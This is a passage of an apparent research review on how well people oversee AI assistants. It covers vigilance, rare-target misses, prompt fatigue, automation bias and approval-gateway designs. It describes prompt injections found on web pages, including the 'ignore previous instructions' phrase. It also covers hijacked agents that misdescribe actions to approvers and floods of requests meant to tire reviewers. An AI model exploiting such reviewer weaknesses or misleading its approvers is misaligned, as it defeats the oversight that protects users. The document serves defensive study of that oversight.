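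Aljumaily and colleagues assumed all the figures for their simulated reviewer, including the 90% starting point, the effect of routine requests and the 7% loss per attempt, and measured none of them on people. They tested another of their assumptions, that models obey stronger attacks more often, on a real model and found it was wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also assumes how quickly approvers tire, and the best policy for when to ask depends on the numbers chosen. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

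A reviewer's starting hit rate matters most when the cap is low. If a reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, a single harmful request would succeed about 86% of the time, so even a cap of one would give little protection.

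## How well people read when attacks are rare and content is plentiful

Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that a fresh reviewer refuses 90% of harmful actions. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for people who read an assistant's tool output day after day, so the best evidence comes from people who watch radar screens, search luggage and X-rays, or respond to security warnings. Their attention declines during a long watch, they miss more targets when targets are rare, and they pay less and less attention to repeated messages. The experiments on long watches and rare targets involve people who examine material themselves, as a reader or endorser does, while most of the research on repeated messages involves people who answer prompts, as an approver does.

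### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators flying over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch, even though they were well trained and had an obvious reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had volunteers watch a clock-like display for two hours and report when the hand made a double step. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

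*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

The psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues spent decades studying what makes the decline better or worse. In a list that Warm and Berch adapted from earlier work, performance depends on which sense the person uses, how much the signal stands out, how predictable its time and place are, the harmless events around it, and how complex the task is. The harmless events seem to matter most. People detect fewer signals when events arrive faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

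Warm was also a co-author of an experiment on computer security. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 volunteers watch columns of internet addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. The volunteers detected these shares of the matches:

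| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | First 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 75% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% |

Each condition had only six people, and in the slow condition with rare matches they saw about 24 matches in total per ten-minute period, so the individual figures are rough. The overall effects of speed and time were still clear, and people did worst when the material came fast and matches were rare.

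This effect probably matters least for people who use an assistant for their own work, because they read a few emails at a time, at their own pace and with interruptions. It matters more for employees whose whole job is to endorse content or approve actions for a company's agents, but even for them the evidence is mixed when the material is complicated. The chapter describes experiments in which people monitored up to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

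### Missing what seldom appears

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target and changed only how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets at a prevalence of 10% or below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

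In real work, the items people are looking for can appear far less than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players search for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Someone who has learned to spot fake invoices may therefore miss a kind of fraud they have hardly ever seen.

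In the most relevant experiment, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people did a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, dropping by about the same amount each time the attack rate halved.

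The participants read and handled messages, so this is evidence about readers rather than approvers, but there isn't much of it. The sample was 33 students, according to geeks.fyi's *Phishing psychology*, and each person in the 1% condition would have received only three attacks. If the three groups were equal in size, the result at 1% depends on about 33 attacks in total.

Sawyer and Hancock conclude that a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest, because the remaining attacks are rarer. They call this the prevalence paradox. Filters still help, but less than a designer might expect. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and a person catches 70% of them, missing 30. If a filter removes 90 of the 100 and the person's hit rate on the remaining ten drops to 40%, the person misses six. That is far fewer than 30, but twice the three that a designer would expect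 from multiplying the filter's 10% miss rate by the person's original 30%.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute the misses mostly to mind wandering. This difference matters for a payment tool, where a short delay for cancelling would help a user who clicked too fast and realised it a second later, but not one who never took in the account number.

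### Warnings that keep coming back

Unlike the decline over a long watch, habituation is tied to a particular message and can last for days. Vance, Anderson and colleagues measured people's brain activity and eye movements as they repeatedly saw the same security warnings over a working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment with permission warnings on people's own phones, users heeded the warnings less over time.

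The same thing seems to happen with coding agents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that frequent prompts often lead users to approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn toolmakers that repeated approval may come from fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Both papers are about approvals. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers also fits this pattern.

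However, habituation doesn't make all warnings useless. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt used data from Chrome and Firefox to study how people responded to real browser warnings. Most people turned back at Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, while most clicked through Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate. Differences this large show that design matters, but design may not explain all of them, because harmless sites often have certificate problems and users had good reason to take those warnings less seriously.

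Doctors have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about allergies and drug interactions. They override a large share of these alerts, in many hospitals most of them. An override can be correct, for example when the doctor already knows about an interaction and is monitoring the patient for it. Separating careless decisions from correct ones requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which neither the override rate nor the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts provides.

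### Sensitivity and criterion

Those two rates don't directly show why a person has a low hit rate. The person may be unable to tell malicious items from harmless ones, or may be able to tell them apart but need strong evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each item gives the reader some level of suspicion, which it treats as a number. For harmless items, this number follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For malicious items, the curve has the same shape but a mean of *d′*. The reader flags an item when the suspicion exceeds a threshold *k*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f* are:

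*h* = Φ(*d′* − *k*)  and  *f* = Φ(−*k*)

The distance *d′* is the reader's sensitivity, and the threshold *k* is their criterion. Someone who catches 70% of malicious items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has *d′* ≈ 2.17 and *k* ≈ 1.64. If the same person becomes more reluctant to flag items and *k* rises to 2.69, they catch only 30% of malicious items and wrongly flag about 0.35% of harmless ones, although their sensitivity has not changed.

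When targets are rare, people miss more of them, mostly because they need more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and one near 50%. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

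Researchers have disputed the cause of the decline over a long watch since 1963, when one pair blamed the criterion and another blamed sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an early attempt to reconcile the two explanations, in which the criterion shifts when events come slowly, and sensitivity falls as well when they come fast. They add a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. Someone who isn't looking reports neither real targets nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes.

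### The best criterion

Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for a particular job. Let *p* be the chance that an item is malicious, given everything the reader has noticed about it. Flagging is worthwhile when *p* times the benefit of flagging a malicious item exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss from flagging a harmless one. Rearranged, this means that the reader should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a malicious item as from a harmless one. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula, which in words is:

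β = (share harmless ÷ share malicious) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

In terms of the threshold, *k* = *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*.

Suppose 10 items in 10,000 are malicious, so the first ratio is 999. If a false alarm were as bad as a miss, β would be 999, and the reader above would do best to flag almost nothing, catching fewer than 2% of the attacks. When attacks are rare and false alarms are disruptive, a low hit rate can therefore result from sensibly ignoring weak evidence rather than from inattention.

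For the supplier's email, a miss costs £8,200. Suppose a false alarm costs £5, for a five-minute phone call to the supplier, and correct decisions have no value beyond avoiding these costs. Then β = 999 × 5 ÷ 8,200, or about 0.61. The best threshold is now about 0.86. At that threshold, the reader catches roughly 90% of the frauds and phones the supplier about roughly one in five genuine emails. Over 10,000 emails, the losses and phone calls would cost about £17,600, compared with £27,100 for the reader who catches 70% and flags 5%.

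Hardly anyone would phone that often, because they would have to make about 2,000 unnecessary calls to find nine frauds, and the money saved may go to the company rather than the person making the calls. Gawron also describes the vicious circle hypothesis, which holds that people judge how common targets are partly from how often they say "yes". As they become stricter, they say "yes" less often, conclude that targets are rarer still, and become stricter again.

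### Ten attacks in 10,000 items

The table below shows how different readers perform on 10,000 items, 10 of them malicious. Reading takes one minute per item, or 167 hours in all. The last column adds a five-minute check for every flagged item.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Hours of reading per attack caught | Hours including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 7 | 500 | 24 | 30 |
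| 30% | 0.35% | 3 | 35 | 56 | 57 |
| 90% | 20% | 9 | 2,000 | 19 | 37 |
| 75% | 25% | 7.5 | 2,500 | 22 | 50 |

The first reader spends about three working days on each attack caught. Only 7 of the 507 items they flag are malicious, so they raise about 71 false alarms for every attack they catch. The second row shows the same person using a stricter criterion for flagging. They raise few false alarms and have a much more pleasant job, but each attack caught takes 56 hours of reading, and seven attacks get through. At the hit rate of Anthropic's testers, who were approving commands rather than reading content, each attack caught would take about 120 hours.

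The last row is based on *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, in which people sorted phishing emails from genuine ones. They judged about three in four of each correctly, which implies a false-alarm rate of around 25%, five times the rate in the first row. They knew they were looking for phishing, which should have helped. People chose to seek more information for only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. The five-minute checks in the table may therefore be optimistic, since many people don't check at all.

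The hours spent on review are an added burden only when the user wouldn't otherwise have read the content, as with most of the pages an assistant fetches during web research.

### How common the attacks really are

One attack in 1,000 items is a convenient assumption, but it may be too low for email. Hakim et al. (2020) cite an estimate that one message in 392 is a phishing attempt, or about 26 in 10,000, although a mail filter would remove many of them before the user saw them.

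Prompt injections on ordinary web pages are much rarer. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for almost 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. A person reading one page a minute would take about 2,070 hours on average, more than a normal working year, to reach one with an injection.

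A person reading a web page would probably not notice an injection in it. Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 injections, some of them from two search engines for internet-connected machines. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as page headers and comments in the code. Most of the rest were hidden by tricks such as matching the text colour to the background, or had disappeared by the time the researchers looked. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible to a person.

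Most of the injections weren't attempts to steal anything, either. The most common one was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of others were notices telling AI companies not to use the page's content or attempts to expose automated visitors, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a model's instructions.

This rate matters to an endorser. Injections in ordinary web pages are extremely rare and nearly always invisible, so asking people to find them looks hopeless. It matters much less to a reader under raw display, where an instruction to return random numbers does nothing. That reader needs to know how often pages contain false claims meant to deceive people, which the survey didn't measure.

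Eight in a million is also a lower bound, because the search would miss unusual wording, most other languages, text inside images, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Rates also vary widely between sites. They are higher on job listings and shopping sites, for example, so an assistant that screens job applicants would encounter more injections than one that looks up train times.

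Most importantly, the survey doesn't cover targeted attacks. A public crawl contains no private mailboxes or company files, and a fraudster who has chosen a victim can contact them directly instead of waiting for them to find the right web page. If five of the 200 emails a user receives in a week come from the fraudster, the base rate for that user is 2.5%, whatever it is for everyone else. An attacker can also keep attacks rare. Sawyer and Hancock raise the possibility of deliberately exploiting the prevalence effect, and a patient attacker might send one convincing email a year to someone who has stopped expecting any.

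### Reading an email for its own sake

A person in a search experiment only has to find the target, whereas the user of an assistant wants the email for some other reason, which could make them better or worse at spotting fraud.

People reading their own email know things that experimental participants don't. They may remember that a supplier always invoices at the end of the month, or that nobody there would write "Dear valued partner". Emails also vary more than permission prompts, so people should habituate less to their content. But if every email had the same banner saying that it came from an outsider, users would probably stop noticing the banner within days.

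Someone paying an invoice looks for the amount and the due date, not for evidence that the invoice is fake. They can also have doubts and pay it anyway. *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis) separates deciding whether an email is phishing from deciding what to do with it. Most search experiments measure only the first decision.

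A bigger difference is that a gun in a suitcase looks different from a hairdryer, but a false account number looks like a real one. If nothing in the email distinguishes fraud from a genuine change of bank, the user's sensitivity (*d′*) is zero, and catching 70% of such frauds means flagging 70% of the genuine emails too. The large differences between emails in the hospital phishing trial suggest that sensitivity depends heavily on how well the attacker writes.

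Approvers can face the same problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a permission prompt for a command that builds a software project. The command looks harmless, but the project contains a malicious component that reads the user's login key. Nothing in the prompt reveals this, so a person who refuses the command is guessing.

Laboratory experiments also differ from real work in how much feedback people get. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was considerably larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of an assistant seldom get such feedback on the emails they let through, and may learn of a fraud only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. Experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the prevalence effect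 for readers. But users do get feedback on the emails they flag. When they phone a supplier to check an invoice, the supplier almost always confirms that it is genuine, which would probably discourage them from phoning next time.

Of the three effects, the prevalence effect seems the most likely to carry over to people reading raw content. It appears across many kinds of search, among professionals, and in at least one small experiment with email. It is also hard to correct. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of search in which targets were frequent and people got feedback improved detection, and these also led to more false alarms.

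The most direct remedy is to show people fewer harmless items. Suppose software compares account numbers with those on file and shows reviewers only the emails that contain new ones. If this reduces the 10,000 emails to 200, including all ten frauds, a reader with the same 70% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate still catches seven. They now raise about 10 false alarms instead of 500 and spend 29 minutes reading per attack caught instead of 24 hours. Their hit rate might also improve, because one email in 20 is now malicious instead of one in 1,000. But the rule would miss an attack that contains no account number, such as an email asking for copies of last year's invoices.

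## Whether the assistant's presence weakens the reader's judgement

A reader who knows that software has already compared the account numbers may look less closely at the rest of the email. Psychologists studied this kind of reliance in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before AI assistants existed. They describe both automation bias, in which people follow an aid instead of checking other evidence, and complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works.

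Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the aid failed to report, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose an assistant summarises the supplier's email. The user makes an omission error if the summary leaves out the change of bank and the user pays without opening the email. The user makes a commission error if the summary wrongly lists the account as the one on file and the user pays although last year's invoice shows a different number.

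### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in all.

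Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
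| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students who had only the gauges and map missed 3% of the same events. Ordinary inattention therefore can't explain the difference. On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was about 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

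The aid still improved their overall performance, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Relying on an aid works well when its mistakes are random, but less well against an attacker, who can keep trying different emails until one gets past the aid and then send more like it. An assistant that improves a user's judgement of ordinary email could therefore still make the user easier to defraud.

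In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions reduced either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two errors in training followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of 6, compared with 3.84 after normal training), but they were no better at noticing events the aid had missed.

These were students doing a demanding task for course credit, and attention seems to be the deciding factor. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. An accounts clerk who approves payments between phone calls is in much the same position as the students with the joystick,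 but someone who sits down to read a single email is not.

### Putting the evidence next to the advice

People might follow a computer's wrong advice because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it but trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka had 70 students imagine they were pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

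On a scale where +1 means following the computer and −1 means following the gauges, the students' choices averaged 0.01, so there was no overall bias. Students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. The average was −0.01 for 69 other students given a similar story about a car's warning system. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they didn't check the gauges. In the aircraft story, though, some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, which the average doesn't show.

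This is encouraging for raw display, and for the less laborious alternative of showing the original email next to a model's summary. But Skitka's students had an easier job than someone reading email, because the researchers pointed out the conflict, made sure the students understood it, and told them how far to trust each source. Later experiments with automated aids found that some people look at contradictory evidence but discount it or fail to take it in.

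### No verdict, but perhaps an implied one

Under raw display, no model reads the supplier's email, so none can tell the user that the email is safe. Supporters can argue that this removes the source of the bias. They are right about commission errors, because a user who gets no recommendation can't follow a wrong one. The user is much like the students who had only the gauges and map, and those students missed very little. Raw display also avoids the false reassurance that a hijacked model could put in a summary.

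Omission errors are harder to rule out, because they depend on what the user believes the assistant is doing. The assistant still chose the search, the mail software picked and ordered the results, and the controller put one email on the screen. Someone used to ordinary assistants, which read emails and sometimes warn about them, may take this selection as confirmation of who sent the email, and the lack of a warning as a sign that the email is safe.

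Signal detection theory gives a rough sense of how large this effect could be. A reader who believes that an assistant has already removed nine out of ten attacks should demand about ten times as much evidence before flagging an email. For the reader in the earlier example, who caught 70% of attacks, this raises the threshold by ln(10)/2.17, or about 1.06, which cuts the hit rate to about 30%. Under raw display the assistant has removed nothing, so the reader has become less suspicious for no reason. Real people won't adjust this exactly, and it is unclear how many users would hold this belief.

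The nearest evidence comes from search engines, which also select and order text that other people wrote. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) cites eye-tracking and click studies in which users paid most attention to the top result and few continued past the first screen. Users also tend to click on results because of their position rather than relevance, according to research cited in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025). The closest parallel to raw display is the featured snippet, a passage from a web page that a search engine shows above the other results. Inaccurate snippets significantly affect people's judgements of what is credible.

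Participants in workshops described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) said they expected search results to be free of bias and commercial influence. This expectation is about fairness, and is little evidence of whether they also expected results to be free of fraud. They also asked for a way to remove unverified information, which suggests they knew that search engines don't already do this.

There is experimental evidence that removing a machine's verdict removes a source of error, but the argument about implied vetting rests on an analogy with search engines. The analogy is imperfect because a search engine ranks pages by relevance, so clicking on the top result is often sensible. Researchers could test the argument directly and fairly cheaply by showing people the same emails in an ordinary mail program and in an assistant's window, then comparing the hit rates and false-alarm rates.

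### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how an assistant's choices affect what people look at, although it tested people supervising a web-browsing agent rather than people reading raw content. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data or an extra item added to the shopping basket. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. The researchers didn't tell them what the study was about.

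Supervising the agent raised the share of people who avoided the manipulation on ten of the sites, made no difference on four and lowered it on two. (Tang and colleagues' count of 14 improvements seems to include the four sites where it made no difference.) The average across all 16 rose from 72% to 85%. The biggest gain was on the ticked box, which 33% avoided alone and 80% when supervising. On a site that falsely implied that users had to create an account, the share fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a result by about nine percentage points.

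There are several reasons to doubt that people's judgement improved. The supervisors watched recordings of Operator and could pause the video, let it continue or skip the task, but they couldn't take over. Tang and colleagues counted stopping the task as avoiding the manipulation, but people often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Every site contained a manipulation, so a supervisor who stopped every task would have scored 100%, and the study couldn't measure false alarms.

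Operator itself also accounted for much of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are a better test of the person. On average, 54% of people avoided them when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. People nearly always examined the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, but almost half of these manipulations still succeeded.

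People seemed to notice less manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. A difference this small could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the interviews. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had looked only at the browser tab it opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

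These remarks are the best support for the argument about implied vetting, because the agent's choice seems to have narrowed what people looked at. An assistant that shows five raw web pages out of 30 might do the same. But Operator had read the sites and chosen among the products, so relying on its choice was more reasonable than it would be under raw display.

### Code that passed its checks

People who supervise an agent can also work hard at checking its output and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it had a visible failure that they detected. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

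People found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the failures for which they gave a rating, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

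Most people did check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks, but often it was something that couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to work out a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would show nothing wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should be zero. People produced evidence of this kind in 35 cases, failed to recognise what it meant in five, and recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it in another four. (They fixed the remaining two of the 28 defects by other means.)

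A user who rereads the supplier's email and checks the arithmetic may feel more confident, even though neither step would reveal a false account number.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. The result fits the idea of complacency, since a single success may have been enough to restore people's trust.

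The study can't show how much the agent's presence contributed to the misses, because nobody reviewed the same code without an agent. Finding a mistake in unfamiliar code is hard anyway. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. The flight simulator experiment is better evidence of an aid's effect, because it compared people's performance on the same events with and without one. The coding study is more useful for its findings about confidence, which imply that a company will learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure.

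### Whether reviewers lose their skill

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage builds up over time. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice, yet has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill matters most.

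The most relevant evidence cited is an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which raised concerns that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Like someone looking for fraud, these doctors have to spot something abnormal among many normal cases. But an observational study can't easily rule out other changes at the same hospitals as the cause, and the doctors were using AI to help with their own work, not supervising an agent.

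Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded brain activity in people writing essays and found weaker connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. This is weak evidence about reviewing, because someone who writes less of an essay may use their brain less while writing and still judge a finished essay well.

Their other evidence includes reports from people who say they struggle to stay engaged or feel their skills slipping. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment similarly said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Such reports are worth taking seriously, but the experiment showed how badly people can judge their own performance.

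Two results from that experiment also count against the stronger claim that reviewing itself makes people worse at reviewing. People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Those who often used AI agents did no worse than those who rarely did. Neither result rules out a decline over months or years. People may have improved because they realised that the tasks contained traps, and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

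It therefore seems plausible that people lose skill at a task when they stop doing it themselves, but there is little evidence that reviewing an agent's work causes this loss. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same people's hit rates and false-alarm rates before and after months of reviewing, and compare the results with those of people who had kept doing the task by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that following a plan with many steps is much more demanding than judging a document. If so, their argument applies more to approvers than to users of raw display, who also have documents to evaluate.

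Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they haven't measured it. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the models will learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. When the reader sees the raw email, there is no model-written summary to become more persuasive, but the outsider who wrote the email may have worked hard to make it convincing.

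One of their remedies is for people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Users of raw display do this every day, since they read their own emails and get to know their suppliers' habits. Designs that show people little of the content give them less practice. A user whose software prompts them about a supplier's payment twice a year may have read none of that supplier's other invoices, and so have nothing to compare the new one with.

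## Whether better displays and questions make human review reliable

A user who has never read a supplier's earlier invoices could still catch the fraud if the software put last year's account number next to the new one. Most proposals for improving human review similarly change what people see or what they must do before they can answer. Researchers have tried a few of these proposals on people reading untrusted email. Most of the other experiments involve people approving an agent's actions, and one used simulated approvers and language models instead of people.

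### Plain text, inactive links and labels of origin

The simplest remedy is a safe display, which shows the supplier's email as plain text and marks any hidden characters. The controller can also print each link's real address without making it clickable, and shorten long runs of blank space that might push something important off the screen. Plain text also reveals the white letters, and an instruction addressed to an AI model is a strong sign of fraud. These measures don't give the user more items to judge, although plain text makes an invoice laid out as a table harder to read.

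Petelka, Berens and colleagues tested inactive links in *Restricting the Link* by asking 1,320 people to check whether the links in 15 emails worked, without mentioning phishing. Most participants saw a warning over three phishing links and one harmless one. Some versions disabled the link in the email, so people could click only the real address shown in the warning. Others blocked clicking for two to five seconds, and some did both. Both measures reduced clicks on the phishing links, but disabling the link worked better than the delay, and the combination worked best.

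The measures also reduced clicks on the harmless link, so part of the effect probably came from people being more cautious in general. They add only a few seconds, and only for links that the software has already flagged as suspicious.

A label of origin tells the reader who sent the content. To prevent forgery, the controller has to take the label from something the sender can't choose, such as a sending domain that the mail server has verified, and display it outside the area where the email appears. Some current software does neither. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested a feature of MCP that lets a server ask the user a question, and found that text imitating trusted labels reached the user's application unchanged.

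A reviewer can read a genuine label at a glance, but the label doesn't establish that the content is true. If a fraudster breaks into a supplier's mailbox, for example, the messages they send from it will carry the supplier's label.

A more demanding version asks users to assign the trust labels themselves. For *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that none offered this, although eight of the academic papers they reviewed had studied it. They believe such labels don't match how people think about their data. This is a reason to have software assign the labels, but it provides little evidence about how well people would use them.

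### Binding an approval to its exact effect

An approval prompt is only as reliable as its description of the action. In many products the agent writes that description, so a hijacked agent can ask permission for one thing and do another. European rules address a similar problem in online banking by requiring the code that confirms a remote payment to be valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

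*Approve What, Exactly?* applies the same idea to agents:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. The gateway builds a card from the call itself and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted.
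4. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest.
5. The gateway runs the call it stored, once, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

Steps 4 and 5 prevent the agent from changing an action after the user approves it, and they work however carelessly the user reads. This protection is often missing. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could measure in tools for building agents, four allowed the action to change between approval and execution.

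Step 3 helps only if the user reads the card, and the researchers didn't test it on people. In one simulation, the agent described a harmful action as the one the user wanted. A simulated approver who compared the display with the task let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 3% with the card. But a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation let through 54% with either display. Removing the explanation from the card cut this to 5%.

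The researchers also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the card. They refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none without it. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals. Excluding those, the rate would have been about 2%. These results are relevant to products that use a model as the approver, but they don't show how often a busy person would notice an extra recipient.

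The gateway asked for an average of 0.75 approvals per harmless task, and a full card presumably takes longer to read than a sentence. Even with limits on how often the agent could ask, a simulated person who received many repeated requests approved a harmful action 45% to 60% of the time.

For the supplier's email, the card would accurately show a payment of £8,200 to the fraudster's account, but the user would still have to realise that the account isn't the supplier's. The gateway can require approval for any payment to a new recipient and mark the recipient as new on the card, which might help.

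### Four ways to ask for approval

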